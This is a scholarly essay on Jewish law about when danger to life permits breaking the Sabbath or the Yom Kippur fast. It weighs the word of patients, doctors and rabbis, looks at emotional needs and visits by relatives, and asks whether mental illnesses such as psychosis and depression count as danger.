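Melamed suggests that people without medical training imagine the same pain had struck on a weekday, during an important meeting or a close relative's wedding. They should go to the hospital on the Sabbath if the medical instruction would be to leave the event at once, and wait if it would be to stay until the end. Imagining such an event helps because people are reluctant to miss a wedding, whereas on an ordinary evening a trip to the hospital may seem a small precaution. The test works well for chest pain, since few doctors would tell a man in his late fifties to wait until the wedding was over.

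Shneur Zalman's modern translator also considers a patient who denies that he is in danger when no doctor is present. Citing the Ketzot Hashulchan, a twentieth-century handbook, he says that people must listen to the patient. If the father says he has heartburn and his wife thinks it is his heart, this rule might keep him at home. Melamed's rule that those present should act at once if they suspect danger would send him to hospital. I think Melamed's rule is safer, because Yannai let a doctor overrule a patient's denial on the grounds that illness may have confused him, and he is just as likely to be confused when no doctor is present.

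### Non-Jewish doctors

A non-Jewish doctor's opinion carries much more weight than a non-Jewish layperson's. Karo writes in Orach Chaim 618:1 (Sefaria translation) that a sick person eats on Yom Kippur on the word of an expert doctor, "even if he is a non-Jew". Kagan says the same about the Sabbath. Shneur Zalman gives women and non-Jews who are doctors the same standing as an observant Jewish man, whether they advise keeping the Sabbath or breaking it. In his view, their opinion can contradict that of a religious Jewish doctor.

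This is surprising, because the rabbis of the Talmud were suspicious of non-Jewish healers. In Posen Library's *The Talmud on Medical Treatment by Non-Jews*, Rabbi Judah forbids Jews to let them make even a small incision. Rabbi Yohanan is reported as allowing them to treat a dangerously ill patient only if the patient is certain to die otherwise. Karo kept a version of this rule. In Sefaria's French translation, *Des cas où il est permis de se faire soigner*, a dangerously ill Jew may not be treated by an idolatrous doctor, for fear of violence, unless the doctor is known for great skill.

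But the Talmud distinguishes between treatment and advice. A Jew may listen when a non-Jewish healer says which drugs are good or bad for an illness. The rabbis feared what the healer might do to a patient, but they trusted his advice because he would assume that the patient would also ask someone else, and lying would damage his reputation. A non-Jewish layperson has no such reputation to protect and, on Kagan's reasoning, also lacks a Jew's regard for the Sabbath.

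The argument from reputation works better against false reassurance than against false alarms, because nobody will know whether a patient who was told to eat could have fasted.

### Doctors who do not keep the Sabbath

In the Mateh Ephraim, Margolioth complained that non-Jewish doctors and non-observant Jewish doctors did not appreciate the importance of fasting on Yom Kippur, so they might tell patients to eat too readily. Elyashiv and Nissim Karelitz, a posek from Bnei Brak who died in 2019, advised patients to ask an observant doctor about the fast if possible, but allowed them to rely on a non-observant one if there was no alternative.

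Melamed also tells patients to ask a "God-fearing" doctor. In *Who Determines Danger?* he explains that he means a moral and responsible person who takes account of both the holiness of the day and the value of life, not someone who wears a particular head-covering. He cites Kagan for the view that the deciding factor is the doctor's trustworthiness, and he sees no difference here between Jews and non-Jews. By this standard, a secular cardiologist who asks how much the fast means to her patient and thinks carefully about whether he can keep it is a better choice than an observant one who gives every patient the same answer.

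Margolioth's complaint also gives no reason to distrust a non-observant doctor who tells a patient to fast. If she thinks the fast is pointless and still says the patient can safely keep it, her medical opinion can't come from piety. There may be more reason to question an observant doctor here, since he may want his patient to fast.

Credibility aside, a patient who needs non-urgent care on the Sabbath should prefer an observant doctor so that nobody does forbidden work for him, according to Peninei Halakha's *Seeing a Non-Observant Doctor*. If a non-observant doctor insists on writing notes in the ordinary way, the patient should even give up the treatment. The rule is more lenient when treatment is extremely urgent, and a patient with chest pain should not ask whether the emergency doctor keeps the Sabbath.

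### How large a role does the Shulchan Aruch give to doctors?

*The Medical Cosmology of Halakha* (2018), by Zackary Berger, sorts the illnesses in chapter 328 into five groups: sensitive limbs, internal organs, animal wounds, life-threatening illness, and general aches. For each kind of illness, it records whether the text mentions an expert, a physician, the patient, a non-Jew, or nobody in particular. Most of the conditions had no expert attached, though Berger had expected physicians to be named most often because they knew more. Physicians had a larger role in a second table he made from the Mishnah Berurah.

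| Who judges | Shulchan Aruch | Mishnah Berurah |
|---|---|---|
| A layperson, or nobody named | Internal wounds, the back of the hand or foot, eye conditions, bites, high fever, abscesses | Largely the same, with gum disease and scurvy among the internal conditions |
| Expert | Wounds that are not internal | The same, and all life-threatening diseases |
| Physician | External wounds | The same, and all life-threatening diseases |
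| Patient | Wounds that are not internal | The same |

Berger explains the first result by comparing the chapter to triage, the quick sorting of patients by urgency. Karo was writing for people at home who had to decide what to do at once, so he cared more about what might happen to the patient than about the name of the disease. Berger explains the second result using the sociologist Nicholas Jewson's argument that between 1770 and 1870 medicine shifted its attention from the sick person to the diseased organ and then to the cell. Kagan wrote after that shift, when the physician's knowledge may have seemed more necessary.

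The explanation of the first result is persuasive, but Berger's table overstates how much Karo trusted laypeople. It puts conditions that a layperson judges in the same row as conditions for which Karo doesn't say who decides. Karo names nobody for an internal wound because the law already classes such wounds as dangerous, and the family only has to recognise one.

The change between the two codes is also less clear than it looks in the tables. Berger deliberately treats each text as a single whole and doesn't trace where its rules came from. But Maimonides had already told people to break the Sabbath whenever a doctor considered a condition dangerous, even an external one, so Kagan could have taken the physician's role in life-threatening disease from much older sources. And a commentary that gathers earlier opinions will naturally mention more people than the code it explains. Berger acknowledges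 that testing his idea would require tracing the rules through the intervening commentaries.

Berger also misreads paragraph 10. He says that when there is disagreement about an external wound, some authorities in the Shulchan Aruch would not listen to the physician, because even a layperson is something of an expert. The opinion there lets laypeople act without a physician, but not overrule one. When two doctors disagree, Karo tells the household to break the Sabbath. Berger is therefore wrong to contrast the Shulchan Aruch with Gombiner, who followed the doctor calling for treatment.

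Berger is right, though, that Karo's categories are hard to apply to modern diagnoses. He asks whether necrotising fasciitis, a bacterial infection that destroys the tissue of a limb and can kill quickly, is an external or an internal wound. A family might think it external because of where it starts and wait for an expert, but given how dangerous it is, they should treat it like any internal wound and leave at once.

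### What is left for the rabbi?

Rabbis still have to say how much danger is enough. Klapper wrote about this after a woman with long COVID asked him to address it publicly. He kept meeting people who feared that rabbis would only ask whether a doctor thought fasting might kill them. Some had decided to eat without asking a rabbi, and others meant to fast although it would seriously damage their health.

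One of Klapper's questions was whether people may break the law to stop a thirty-year-old from developing a heart condition that would make fatal disease much more likely, but only after the age of sixty. A cardiologist can estimate the risk but can't say whether a danger thirty years away justifies breaking the law. Klapper found support for a low threshold in a 1935 responsum by the Polish rabbi Aryeh Tzvi Frommer, who read "live by them" to mean that a person should not even be endangered by the commandments. On Frommer's reading, a patient can be endangered without any immediate chance of death. Given the same medical evidence, a rabbi who accepts this will tell more people to eat than one who doesn't.

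Margolioth, whom Kagan cites, concluded that the posek (the rabbi who rules on the question) also has the final say on whether a doctor is credible. This seems to bring the rabbi into the medical side of the decision, and there is an old precedent for that. In the Tosefta, sages had to decide whether a woman who was passing what looked like red scabs was ritually impure. They called in doctors, who said that she had an internal wound. In the Babylonian Talmud's version, the doctors also advised putting the scabs in water to see whether they dissolved.

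Asher ben Yehiel asked why the sages needed both the doctors and the water, when either should have been enough. Sofer answered that doctors are believed about what can happen in general, but not about what has happened in a particular body. The doctors established that such wounds exist, and the water showed that this woman had one.

Rabbis who took this attitude to danger would seldom have reason to overrule a warning. A doctor who says that chest pain like the father's can come from a blocked artery is making a general claim, and on Sofer's view people can believe her. She may not be able to prove that his artery is blocked, but the possibility is enough to permit breaking the Sabbath.

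The timing of the questions also makes Margolioth's rule easier to reconcile with the ban on stopping to ask. A patient usually knows weeks before Yom Kippur that he is ill, so he has time to ask a rabbi whether his doctor can be trusted and to find another if necessary. The father at dinner doesn't have that time. Melamed tells his students not to bring him urgent questions, because a rabbi is not "a doctor, paramedic, or a commander". The most urgent questions he receives are about abortion, and those usually allow a couple of days.

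Even when there is time, a rabbi should be careful about using his authority to judge whether a doctor is credible. If he decides that a doctor is too cautious and tells the patient to fast, he has in effect made a medical judgment without examining the patient. He would do better to send the patient to a doctor he trusts.

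## Does the patient's word also cover medicines, travel and reassurance?

The Talmud lets a patient overrule a hundred doctors about food, and a faint man can feel that he needs to eat. Nobody feels a need for a scan or a particular drug in the same way. An asthmatic comes close, because he may have learnt from earlier attacks which medicine opens his airways, but the father with the tight chest has no such experience.

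Later rabbis still extended the patient's authority to treatment and travel, arguing that his request may be a sign of real danger and that refusing him could harm him even if he is wrong.

### A remedy the doctor thinks unnecessary

Radbaz considered a patient who asks on the Sabbath for a medicine that his doctor thinks he can do without. He answered that the patient should get it as long as the doctor confirms that it will do no harm, according to *Should Sabbath Prohibitions Be Overridden to Provide Emotional Support* (Greenberger and Mor, 2016), a review in the Rambam Maimonides Medical Journal. Shneur Zalman's chapter on the Sabbath has the same rule for treatments, and *Illnesses which require a Doctors evaluation* shows that he based it on "the heart knows".

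According to Yeshaya Steinberger (1992), in *חולה שיש בו סכנה*, a Hebrew article on the dangerously ill patient, Radbaz thought that the patient knows best about food and the doctor about medicines. The patient still gets his medicine because only he is warning of danger. The doctor has said only that the drug is unnecessary, so the only risk in giving it is breaking the Sabbath needlessly, and the patient's claim is enough to create a doubt about whether his life is in danger. If the doctor says that the drug will harm him, there is danger whether or not he takes it, and people follow whoever knows more.

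Gombiner cited Radbaz in two notes that seem to conflict. When a doctor warns that what the patient wants will hurt him, Gombiner follows the doctor in his note on the Sabbath but the patient in his note on Yom Kippur. Later commentators explained that the Sabbath note is about medicines and the Yom Kippur note is about food. Steinberger observes that this makes the ruling depend on who knows more, and that doctors now know more about food as well. If he is right, a surgeon who forbids a patient to eat before an operation should be obeyed on Yom Kippur too.

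Kagan added another limit in the Biur Halacha on chapter 328. If the illness is known and the patient demands a treatment that doctors believe is ineffective, people heed the doctors. When a doctor calls a drug unnecessary, she is judging how ill the patient is, and the patient may feel something the doctor has missed. But no patient can feel whether a drug is effective in people generally. So a man with a viral infection can't have someone break the Sabbath to fetch antibiotics, however sure he is that he needs them.

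Kagan's limit doesn't require the father to stay home, because his illness is not known and he is asking for an examination, not a remedy. The examination would help him by showing what is wrong, and the doctor at the table would have little basis for calling a cardiogram ineffective.

### Can he establish that he is in danger?

Maimonides's wording is a more serious obstacle. He wrote that a *dangerously ill* patient who asks for food on Yom Kippur eats on his own word, even if expert doctors say he needn't. Yitzchak Ze'ev Soloveitchik, a twentieth-century Talmudist from the rabbinic family of Brisk, inferred that others must already know the patient is dangerously ill. On his reading, the household can rely on the principle that "the heart knows" to decide what the patient needs, but not to establish that he is in danger.

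Soloveitchik relied on Rabbenu Tam, the leading French Talmudist of the twelfth century. Moshe Mordechai Farbstein's article on the definition of doubtful danger, *גדרי "ספק פיקוח נפש"* (1994), quotes the dispute. Some earlier authorities would feed a patient on Yom Kippur only if he said that he would be in danger without food. Rabbenu Tam asked how sick people could know this, since they are neither prophets nor experts. He would feed anyone who knew it was Yom Kippur and said that his illness made the fast unbearable.

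Steinberger sets out what follows from each position, and neither is more lenient throughout.

| | Can the patient establish that he is in danger? | What may people do once the danger is known? |
|---|---|---|
| Soloveitchik, following Rabbenu Tam | No, an expert has to | Meet his needs, even if going without would not endanger him |
| Opponents of Rabbenu Tam | Yes, he counts as an expert on himself | Only what bears on the danger |

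If Soloveitchik is right, the dinner guest who has diagnosed heartburn may not drive the father to hospital just because the father insists. If Soloveitchik's opponents are right, everyone present must help the father get there, and Steinberger thinks this apparently includes the doctor who disagrees.

Steinberger isn't sure that Soloveitchik meant his reading as a practical ruling, since Soloveitchik may only have been explaining Rabbenu Tam. He also finds the reading hard to reconcile with Radbaz, who let a patient's claim create a doubt about danger. Melamed takes the broader view, writing in *Who Determines Danger?* that a person can sometimes "sense the gravity of his condition more than doctors can". This claim goes further than the Talmud's case of a hungry man required, and many illnesses give no such warning, so the father's case still depends mainly on the doubt.

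### Small needs of a very sick person

A patient in danger will want many things that are not life-saving. Vidal of Tolosa permitted people to meet such a patient's needs on the Sabbath even if he could safely do without them. In another note on chapter 328, Kagan collected authorities who disagreed. He ruled that if going without something would clearly not endanger the patient, only a non-Jew should provide it, and that it is certainly right to be strict about work that the Torah itself forbids.

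An often-quoted text on heating water shows how easily the two positions are confused. Sefaria's English translation of *Torat HaAdam, The Gate of Malady, The Matter of Danger* permits heating water for a patient "either to drink or for comfort", but the Hebrew word translated as "comfort" means recovery. Nahmanides explains that experts have said the patient needs one lot of water for drinking and another for washing, and that nobody should wait to see whether drinking alone will cure him. So the passage permits a treatment that may turn out to be unnecessary, but offers little guidance on comfort.

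Farbstein quotes a separate ruling by Radbaz on minor needs. Radbaz counted himself among the lenient, but he didn't allow breaking the Sabbath for things the patient doesn't need at all, because no life depends on them. He did allow it for a slight need, since neglecting it might lead to a serious one, and even a doubt about a doubt overrides the Sabbath.

Farbstein concludes that Vidal was not permitting mere comforts. As Farbstein reads him, a risk too small to count for a healthy person counts for someone already dangerously ill. For instance, people may warm food for a frail patient because he might then eat more, and there is a slight chance that eating more would strengthen him. People may not warm it if his doctors say that eating less for one day will make no difference to his recovery.

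To show that the threshold can vary, Farbstein reports a ruling he heard from Shlomo Zalman Auerbach. A soldier in Israeli military intelligence decoded a hostile country's messages. On the Sabbath he wanted to decode only those likely to concern Israel and leave the rest, such as a message to an African state, until nightfall. Auerbach told him to decode them all. People drive between cities despite a small risk of death, but they would think a prime minister reckless if he took the same risk with his whole country. This supports Farbstein only in part, because the soldier's risk counted for more when many people were exposed to it, and a patient is one person. Farbstein's medical argument is better. Someone seriously ill has fewer reserves, so the same small setback is more likely to kill him.

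### A lamp for a woman who cannot see

Steinberger begins his article with a baby in Boston who was recovering from complicated surgery. The parents noticed that touching him changed the trace on his electronic monitor, and they feared that this would break the Sabbath. Before the Sabbath began, the father telephoned Joseph B. Soloveitchik, the city's most prominent Orthodox rabbi and Yitzchak Ze'ev's nephew. The father said that his touch wouldn't cure the child and that withholding it would do no harm. Soloveitchik, almost angry, asked whether he didn't understand that stroking a sick baby gives him calm and human warmth, and then ended the call.

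The baby had asked for nothing and knew nothing about his condition, so "the heart knows" could not apply to him. Soloveitchik's answer is closer to a different principle, settling the mind (*yishuv da'at*). The Talmud (Shabbat 128b) quotes an early ruling that people may light a lamp on the Sabbath for a woman in labour, and objects that this is obvious, because her helpers need to see. It answers that the ruling is needed to include a blind woman. She cannot see the light, but knowing that the people around her can see what she needs calms her.

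"The heart knows" depends on the chance that the patient is right, while settling the mind depends on the effect of his fear, even if he is wrong about what would help. Greenberger and Mor cite Maimonides, who allowed people to whisper a charm over a dangerously ill patient on the Sabbath if he begged for it. Maimonides was sure that charms cure nothing and normally forbade them as superstition, but he wanted to spare the patient extreme anguish.

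Evidence that the patient is mistaken defeats a claim based on "the heart knows", but not one based on fear. Even if doctors prove that a drug does nothing, a patient whom refusal would terrify may still have a claim to it. A patient who calmly asks for an extra dose can appeal to what he feels in his body, but not to the blind woman's lamp, because he isn't afraid. If fear is the only danger and something else would relieve it, such as a doctor explaining the patient's test results, nobody has to break the Sabbath for the drug.

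Fear can justify breaking the Sabbath even when nobody is ill. The Talmud permits breaking down a door on the Sabbath to free a small child locked behind it. Shmuel Wosner, a posek in Bnei Brak who died in 2015, applied this to a trapped adult who panics. Modern medicine gives the idea some support, especially for heart patients. Greenberger and Mor cite research by Moser and colleagues, who found that anxiety in the first hours after a heart attack predicted dangerous complications, including fatal heart rhythm disturbances, even after allowing for the size of the attack.

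### When a patient asks for his son

In 1986 a man who had undergone open-heart surgery felt unwell on the Sabbath and asked for his son to come. Zalman Nehemiah Goldberg, a Jerusalem rabbinic judge, permitted the journey only if the son was certain that his visit could help save his father's life. Greenberger and Mor find this surprising, since the patient's word alone would have been enough for him to be given a drug. The demand for certainty is even odder because Jewish law permits breaking the Sabbath when a danger is only possible, and a son cannot be certain what his visit will do.

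Eliezer Waldenberg distinguished the drug from the son because a drug acts on the illness directly, whereas a visit only improves the patient's mood. In his view, a doctor must therefore first say that the relative's absence could endanger the patient. Greenberger and Mor found that most authorities make a similar distinction, and that it also matters whether the relative would break a Torah prohibition or a rabbinic one. Driving breaks a Torah prohibition, while riding a horse or asking a non-Jew to do forbidden work breaks a prohibition added by the rabbis of antiquity. According to the review's summary, the patient's own feeling that he needs his relative is enough to set aside rabbinic prohibitions, but setting aside Torah prohibitions generally requires confirmation from a health professional or a family member.

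That summary is slightly oversimplified. Shneur Zalman thought that a visit eases suffering but doesn't heal, and he allowed even rabbinic prohibitions to be broken only through a non-Jew. The review also states the rule differently in its conclusion, where it seems to require a doctor's confirmation in rabbinic cases too. The rulings it collects on driving vary widely.

| Authority | What must be true before a relative breaks a Torah prohibition |
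|---|---|
| Ovadia Yosef, on a badly wounded soldier | The soldier asks for him |
| Goldberg, on the heart patient | The relative is certain that his visit could save life |
| Waldenberg | A doctor says that his absence could endanger the patient |
| Wosner | A doctor confirms the danger, unless the patient is a woman who has just given birth |
| Yehoshua Neuwirth, in the last edition of his Sabbath handbook | The patient is on the way to hospital and needs support, or someone to give information |

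Much of the disagreement comes from different views of why the lamp is allowed. Wosner thought childbirth was so emotional that a new mother's peace of mind is always a matter of life and death, but he did not assume this of other patients. Yosef compared the soldier directly to the new mother. In another responsum, the Migdal Hashen, the woman's fear is that nobody will look after her properly in the dark, which fits the Talmud's explanation best. On that reading, the lamp is a good precedent for a daughter who makes sure the nurses know about her mother's allergies, but a weaker one for a daughter who holds her mother's hand.

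Older cases often involved both reassurance and practical care. The nineteenth-century responsa Shoel U'Meshiv let a man ride to his wife on the Sabbath after he heard that she was suffering from acute anxiety in a village where nobody knew her. A later authority pointed out that the husband would also keep her safe and clean. Hospital staff now do much of that, which weakens the comparison with visits today. The husband also broke only a rabbinic law because he went on horseback, whereas the same journey by car breaks a Torah law and is therefore harder to permit.

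Greenberger and Mor hope that medical research will make the rulings more precise. The most relevant study they describe is a trial by Fumagalli and colleagues, which compared 111 intensive-care patients under open visiting with 115 under restricted visiting. Patients with restricted visits had about twice the risk of major heart complications. About six of them died (5.2%), compared with about two (1.8%) under open visiting, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also tested a visiting policy over a whole stay, while a family that keeps the Sabbath is asking about one day.

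The patients' own accounts are more striking, and one said that he might have given up without his family. But only survivors could be interviewed, and those who recovered without visitors had less reason to describe company as life-saving. The research makes it reasonable to believe that a relative can reduce a real danger, but it doesn't show which patients need one before nightfall. The observations of a nurse who has seen a man's pulse and breathing settle when his wife comes in may be better evidence of that than any study. Greenberger and Mor suggest that rabbis may come to treat nurses as authorities on this.

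Mordechai Halperin, an Israeli rabbi and doctor, surveyed the same rulings and gave much simpler advice. He said a relative called to the bedside on the Sabbath should go at once, without working out whether the patient needs him for medical or emotional reasons. A son summoned by telephone can't tell whether his father is lonely or needs someone to give the doctors his medical history, and by the time he found out, it might be too late to help.

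### A better doctor further away

Reassurance also matters in the choice of a doctor. If a dangerously ill patient has a competent doctor nearby but wants a famous one in another city, Zilberstein permits him to do on the Sabbath whatever he would do on a weekday to reach better care. He finds support in the Mishnah, which allows people to summon a midwife from beyond the distance that one may walk on the Sabbath. The Mishnah calls her a "wise woman" rather than the ordinary word for a midwife, and the Tiferes Yisrael, a nineteenth-century commentary, inferred that she may come even if another midwife is already there. The precedent is modest, because the passage permits at most breaking the limit on walking, which is much less serious than driving.

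Zilberstein also holds that a patient who is satisfied with competent care has no duty to look for the best doctor available. This seems inconsistent with allowing anyone to break the Sabbath to reach a better doctor. That permission would seem to depend on the patient needing the better doctor to save his life, in which case he should not be free to stay where he is.

Asher Weiss, a contemporary posek in Jerusalem, answers that the Torah sometimes leaves a decision to the person concerned, and that his decision then creates duties for others. He gives the example of a dying patient in severe pain, who may decline further life-prolonging treatment. Nobody then has to provide it, but if the patient asks for everything possible, others must try to save him, even on the Sabbath. Similarly, a patient may stay with a competent doctor, but if he chooses an expert who may give him a significantly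 better outcome, the people around him must help him reach that expert.

This gives the patient's will more weight than the Yom Kippur passage does, where he only reports a need and the law decides what follows. Weiss's account works when one sensible person could care about the difference between the two doctors and another could ignore it, as with many choices of surgeon. It works less well at the extremes. If the local doctor can't do an operation that the patient must have tonight, the journey is a duty whatever he prefers. If the two doctors are equally good, his preference alone should not justify the drive. He might then appeal to settling the mind, but only if he were frightened.

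### The man with chest pain

Under Melamed's rule, the father goes to hospital to be examined if his claim makes some sense. A tight chest at his age easily meets that condition, and nobody has described him as the kind of worrier whose fears a knowledgeable person may discount.

His wife can go with him. If there is no room in the ambulance, Neuwirth's last edition allows her to follow in another vehicle, to calm him and to tell the staff about his medicines. They should go to the nearest hospital that can treat a heart attack, because the argument for travelling to a better doctor applies only if the delay wouldn't put him at risk.

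His position changes if the hospital runs its tests, rules out a heart problem and diagnoses reflux. If he then demands to be driven to a second hospital that night, he is asking people to break the Sabbath for an illness his doctors have identified and found harmless. By Kagan's standard, the people he asks should decline. If he is still badly frightened, the staff can go through the results with him or keep him under observation until nightfall, neither of which requires a car.

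## Does mental illness count as danger to life?

In the cases so far, the danger was physical, and fear mattered because it could make a physical illness worse. But a physically healthy person can also die because of mental illness. The Talmud has no rule for this as clear as the one about a hundred doctors, so later rabbis worked one out, starting from a passage about a lamp.

### The lamp and the evil spirit

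In Sefaria's translation, Mishnah Shabbat 2:5 exempts someone who puts out a lamp on the Sabbath because he fears gentiles or thieves, because of an "evil spirit", or so that a sick person can sleep, but holds him liable if he does it to save the oil or the wick. Maimonides explained the evil spirit as a kind of melancholia. *Depression*, an article in Where What When, translates his comment as saying that the sufferer loses his mind when he sees light or is among people, and finds peace only in darkness, solitude and desolate places.

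In Sabbath law, "exempt" usually means that an act is forbidden but carries no penalty, so the Mishnah alone does not show that anyone may put out the lamp. The Talmud objects that if the sick person's life is in danger, the Mishnah should have said "permitted". It answers that his life is in danger and the act is permitted. Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Orach Chayim 278:1* explains that the Mishnah uses "exempt" to match "liable" at the end of the list. Sheilot infers from Rashi that the same answer applies to the evil spirit, which would make it a dangerous illness.

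This inference has a gap, because the Talmud had to read the Mishnah as a case of danger only on the view of Rabbi Judah. He held people liable for forbidden work even if they had no use for its usual product. For example, putting out a lamp turns the wick into charcoal, but a melancholic wants only the dark. Rabbi Shimon exempted such work, and the law generally follows him. On his view, the Mishnah could be about a sufferer who is in no danger. Sheilot replies that Nahmanides and Solomon ibn Adret took the other cases on the list to involve danger, and that some evil spirits are dangerous while others are not. That is probably right, but it means a family can't tell from the Mishnah which kind they are facing.

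A passage in the tractate Taanit is better evidence. It lists a person pursued by an evil spirit, along with a besieged city and a sinking ship, as emergencies for which people may cry out in prayer on the Sabbath. Rashi took the spirit to be a demon that makes a man run off and risk a fatal accident. Nissim of Gerona added that the spirit might be an illness, and that the passage includes it because it can be dangerous the same day.

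Modern writers disagree about how to diagnose the melancholia Maimonides describes. Where What When identifies it with depression and notes that some depressed people are sensitive to light. *Mental Illness as Mitzta'er* (Fried and Resnikoff, 2023) compares it to severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a reminder of the trauma may set off dangerous behaviour. Losing one's mind at the sight of light or people sounds more extreme than most depression and may not match any modern diagnosis. For the law, it matters more that Maimonides was describing an illness rather than a demon.

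### A game for a man who had gone mad

Ibn Adret applied the Mishnah to a real patient in responsum 281 of a collection attributed to Nahmanides. A man had sworn in public not to take part in any game for money. He later went mad and partly recovered, but sometimes relapsed. One day people played in front of him and he found relief, so someone asked whether he could be released from his oath.

Ibn Adret allowed the game, though he admitted that it might not calm the man. He argued from the case of the lamp that an evil spirit is a dangerous illness, and added that a possible danger would be enough. He also relied on settling the mind, the principle that lets people light a lamp for a blind woman in labour. Sheilot's account of the case doesn't mention a doctor. The evidence was what onlookers had seen on one day, which would be weak grounds for prescribing a drug but was probably the best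 anyone had.

The leniency still applied after a partial recovery. Jacob Moelin, a German authority of around 1400, exempted a man who was gradually recovering his sanity from fasting on Tisha B'Av, the summer fast that commemorates the destruction of the Temple. Joseph Teomim applied the same ruling to Yom Kippur because of the danger.

*Mind Matters* (Grossman, 2026) quotes two brothers in eighteenth-century Jerusalem who explained more directly how madness could lead to death. Yisrael Meir Mizrachi wrote in Pri Ha'aretz that a man who lacks understanding may endanger himself or take his own life. In Admat Kodesh, Nissim Chaim Moshe Mizrachi conceded that such a man might not be dying of natural causes, but held that he was in danger because he could kill himself. As evidence, he noted that families already kept dangerous objects away from the sufferer and even put him in chains. He also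 recalled two women who had harmed themselves while deranged, one of whom died. The other had recently given birth, and her relatives had not watched her closely enough.

His argument from these precautions resembles Auerbach's later test of whether most people would act at once. Families who resorted to chains plainly believed a life was at stake.

### Danger to life or loss of sanity?

Moshe Feinstein reasoned in the same way about a woman who had become insane after the births of her two children (Igrot Moshe, Even HaEzer 1:65). Her doctors had forbidden another pregnancy, and Feinstein permitted contraception because her insanity endangered both her and the children. He held that even someone who has done no harm so far may begin to, and that nobody can keep such a person under constant guard. He thought it obvious that she should eat on Yom Kippur, because even if the illness itself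 did not kill her, she might kill herself or someone else because of it.

Shmuel Wosner permitted breaking the Sabbath for a person who would otherwise be likely to lose his mind and live as a shoteh, exempt from the commandments (Shevet HaLevi 4:34). His first reason, which Feinstein also gave, was that the person might harm himself, a risk Wosner assumed for every shoteh. His second was Shimon ben Menasya's saying that it is better to break one Sabbath for a man so that he can keep many.

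The Talmud rejected that saying as a proof, but Wosner answered that the saying and Shmuel's "live by them" are both true in practice. He had some support, since the Israeli rabbi Avihud Schwartz points out that medieval authorities quoted the rejected saying and derived laws from it. Gombiner also permitted a parent to break the Sabbath to save a daughter from leaving Judaism. *Laws Concerning One Who is Critically Ill*, a chapter of a modern code, limits that permission. People must break the Sabbath to rescue a Jew from forced conversion, but not to spare him a single forced transgression. By analogy, Wosner's argument should cover a permanent loss of sanity but not brief confusion.

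The analogy is imperfect because a convert who works on the Sabbath sins, while a shoteh who does so is blameless. Wosner must therefore have thought that future observance is worth protecting even when its loss would be nobody's fault. In his argument, sanity matters only for the sake of the commandments, which seems too narrow and is hard to apply to a patient who doesn't keep the Sabbath. Sheilot answers that such a patient may become observant one day, just as Kagan, citing Meiri, allowed for the chance that a dying man would repent.

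Suppose a student is in hospital with a first episode of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Nurses watch him constantly, so he is very unlikely to hurt himself before nightfall. But he is getting worse, and his psychiatrist fears lasting damage unless she drives in to change his treatment. If only danger to life justifies breaking the Sabbath, she should stay at home, because the nurses seem to have removed that danger. On Wosner's additional ground she may go, because the student could permanently lose his sanity.

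Feinstein's argument may lead to the same result. The nurses can guard the student tonight, but nobody can guard him for the rest of his life, and he will be at greater risk if his illness becomes harder to treat. Feinstein accepted this reasoning for other illnesses.

On either ground, the psychiatrist needs a reason not to wait until nightfall on Saturday, so she may not drive if she thinks the new treatment would work just as well then. Sheilot acknowledges that mental decline is usually slow, but argues that even a limited worsening of psychosis can complicate treatment and eventually endanger the patient. It cites Auerbach's view that surgeons should not put off repairing a broken hip until after the Sabbath, even if they see no urgency. The comparison is loose because a psychiatrist may not know how a day's delay affects psychosis, while surgeons have a fair idea of how it affects a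 broken hip.

Abraham offers a third ground in *Medicine*. Some medieval authorities treated the loss of an eye as equal to a danger to life, even if the patient would survive, and Abraham argues that losing one's sanity is no less serious. A reader objected that blindness is permanent, while mental illness often isn't, and Abraham agreed that cases differ. His argument applies to religious and secular patients alike, but only if a threat to an eye counts even when the patient's life isn't at risk, which Rashi and the Tosafists disputed.

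The table shows where the three grounds lead to different results.

| Patient | Risk of harm | "So that he may keep many Sabbaths" | Sanity is like an eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| May hurt himself tonight, and may recover with treatment | Permits treatment | Permits it if his sanity is at stake | Permits it if his sanity is at stake |
| Under constant watch, but may lose his sanity for good | Permits it only if delay adds to a later danger | Permits it | Permits it |
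| Has lost his sanity for good, and may hurt himself | Permits it | Gives no reason | Gives no reason |
| Under constant watch, not observant, and may lose his sanity for good | Permits it only if delay adds to a later danger | Permits it on the chance that he becomes observant | Permits it |
| Confused, in no danger, and sure to recover by morning | Gives no reason | Gives no reason | Gives no reason |

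The risk of harm is a ground for breaking the Sabbath to help a person whose mind will not recover. Kagan's ruling about rescuing a shoteh also applies to him.

The rabbi A. M. Feivelson suggested another approach, which would make an assessment unnecessary. He asked whether insanity could be an internal wound, since it might come from an injury to the brain or nerves. The law lists internal wounds as dangerous. This approach is reasonable for a man who becomes confused after a blow to the head, but if it covered every illness that involves the brain, it would also classify mild phobias, such as a slight fear of spiders, as dangerous.

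### Which conditions are dangerous?

Sheilot groups mental disorders as psychotic, affective (disorders of mood) and neurotic, an older term for conditions that cause suffering but leave a person's grasp of reality intact. It leaves rulings to rabbis who know the field, but gives a general view of the danger in each group.

| Condition | Danger, according to Sheilot | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Dangerous by its nature, because of possible harm and lasting decline | Some episodes are brief, and some delusions leave the person otherwise sane |
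| Severe depression | Dangerous if there is even a slight risk of self-harm | The patient may reason clearly about everything else |
| Mania | Dangerous in its stormy form, because the patient can exhaust himself | He may feel better than ever |
| Anxiety and phobias | Usually not dangerous unless they worsen another serious illness | Wosner treated sudden terror as a possible danger |
| Trauma | Dangerous only in severe forms, though acute attacks need separate discussion | The danger may depend on what the person does when something revives the memory |
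| Eating disorders | Some are dangerous | Malnutrition can kill even if the patient is otherwise lucid |

The grouping puts eating disorders among the generally mildest conditions, which could mislead a family that doesn't read the exceptions. Israel National News quotes Dr. Tomer Mevorach, who considers an anorexic patient with life-threatening malnutrition dangerously ill.

Rabbi Yannai's ruling about confusion from illness fits mania particularly well. A manic man who has hardly slept for four days may insist he needs no help, but a doctor who fears for him can overrule him.

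Writers also disagree about who is a shoteh. Farbstein defines a shoteh as someone whose thinking or behaviour is disordered, whether by mental illness, a brain injury or old age, and insists that the term does not mean "mentally ill". A depressed person is a shoteh only if the depression disorders his thought or conduct, and even then the disorder may have to reach a certain severity. Someone whose disorder is confined to one subject is a "shoteh for one matter", a category in which Mevorach places anorexia. Fried and Resnikoff report a consensus that only psychotic disorders that prevent a person from perceiving reality make him a shoteh. A man who knows that his hands are clean but cannot stop washing them is not a shoteh on that definition, though on Farbstein's he might be one for that matter alone.

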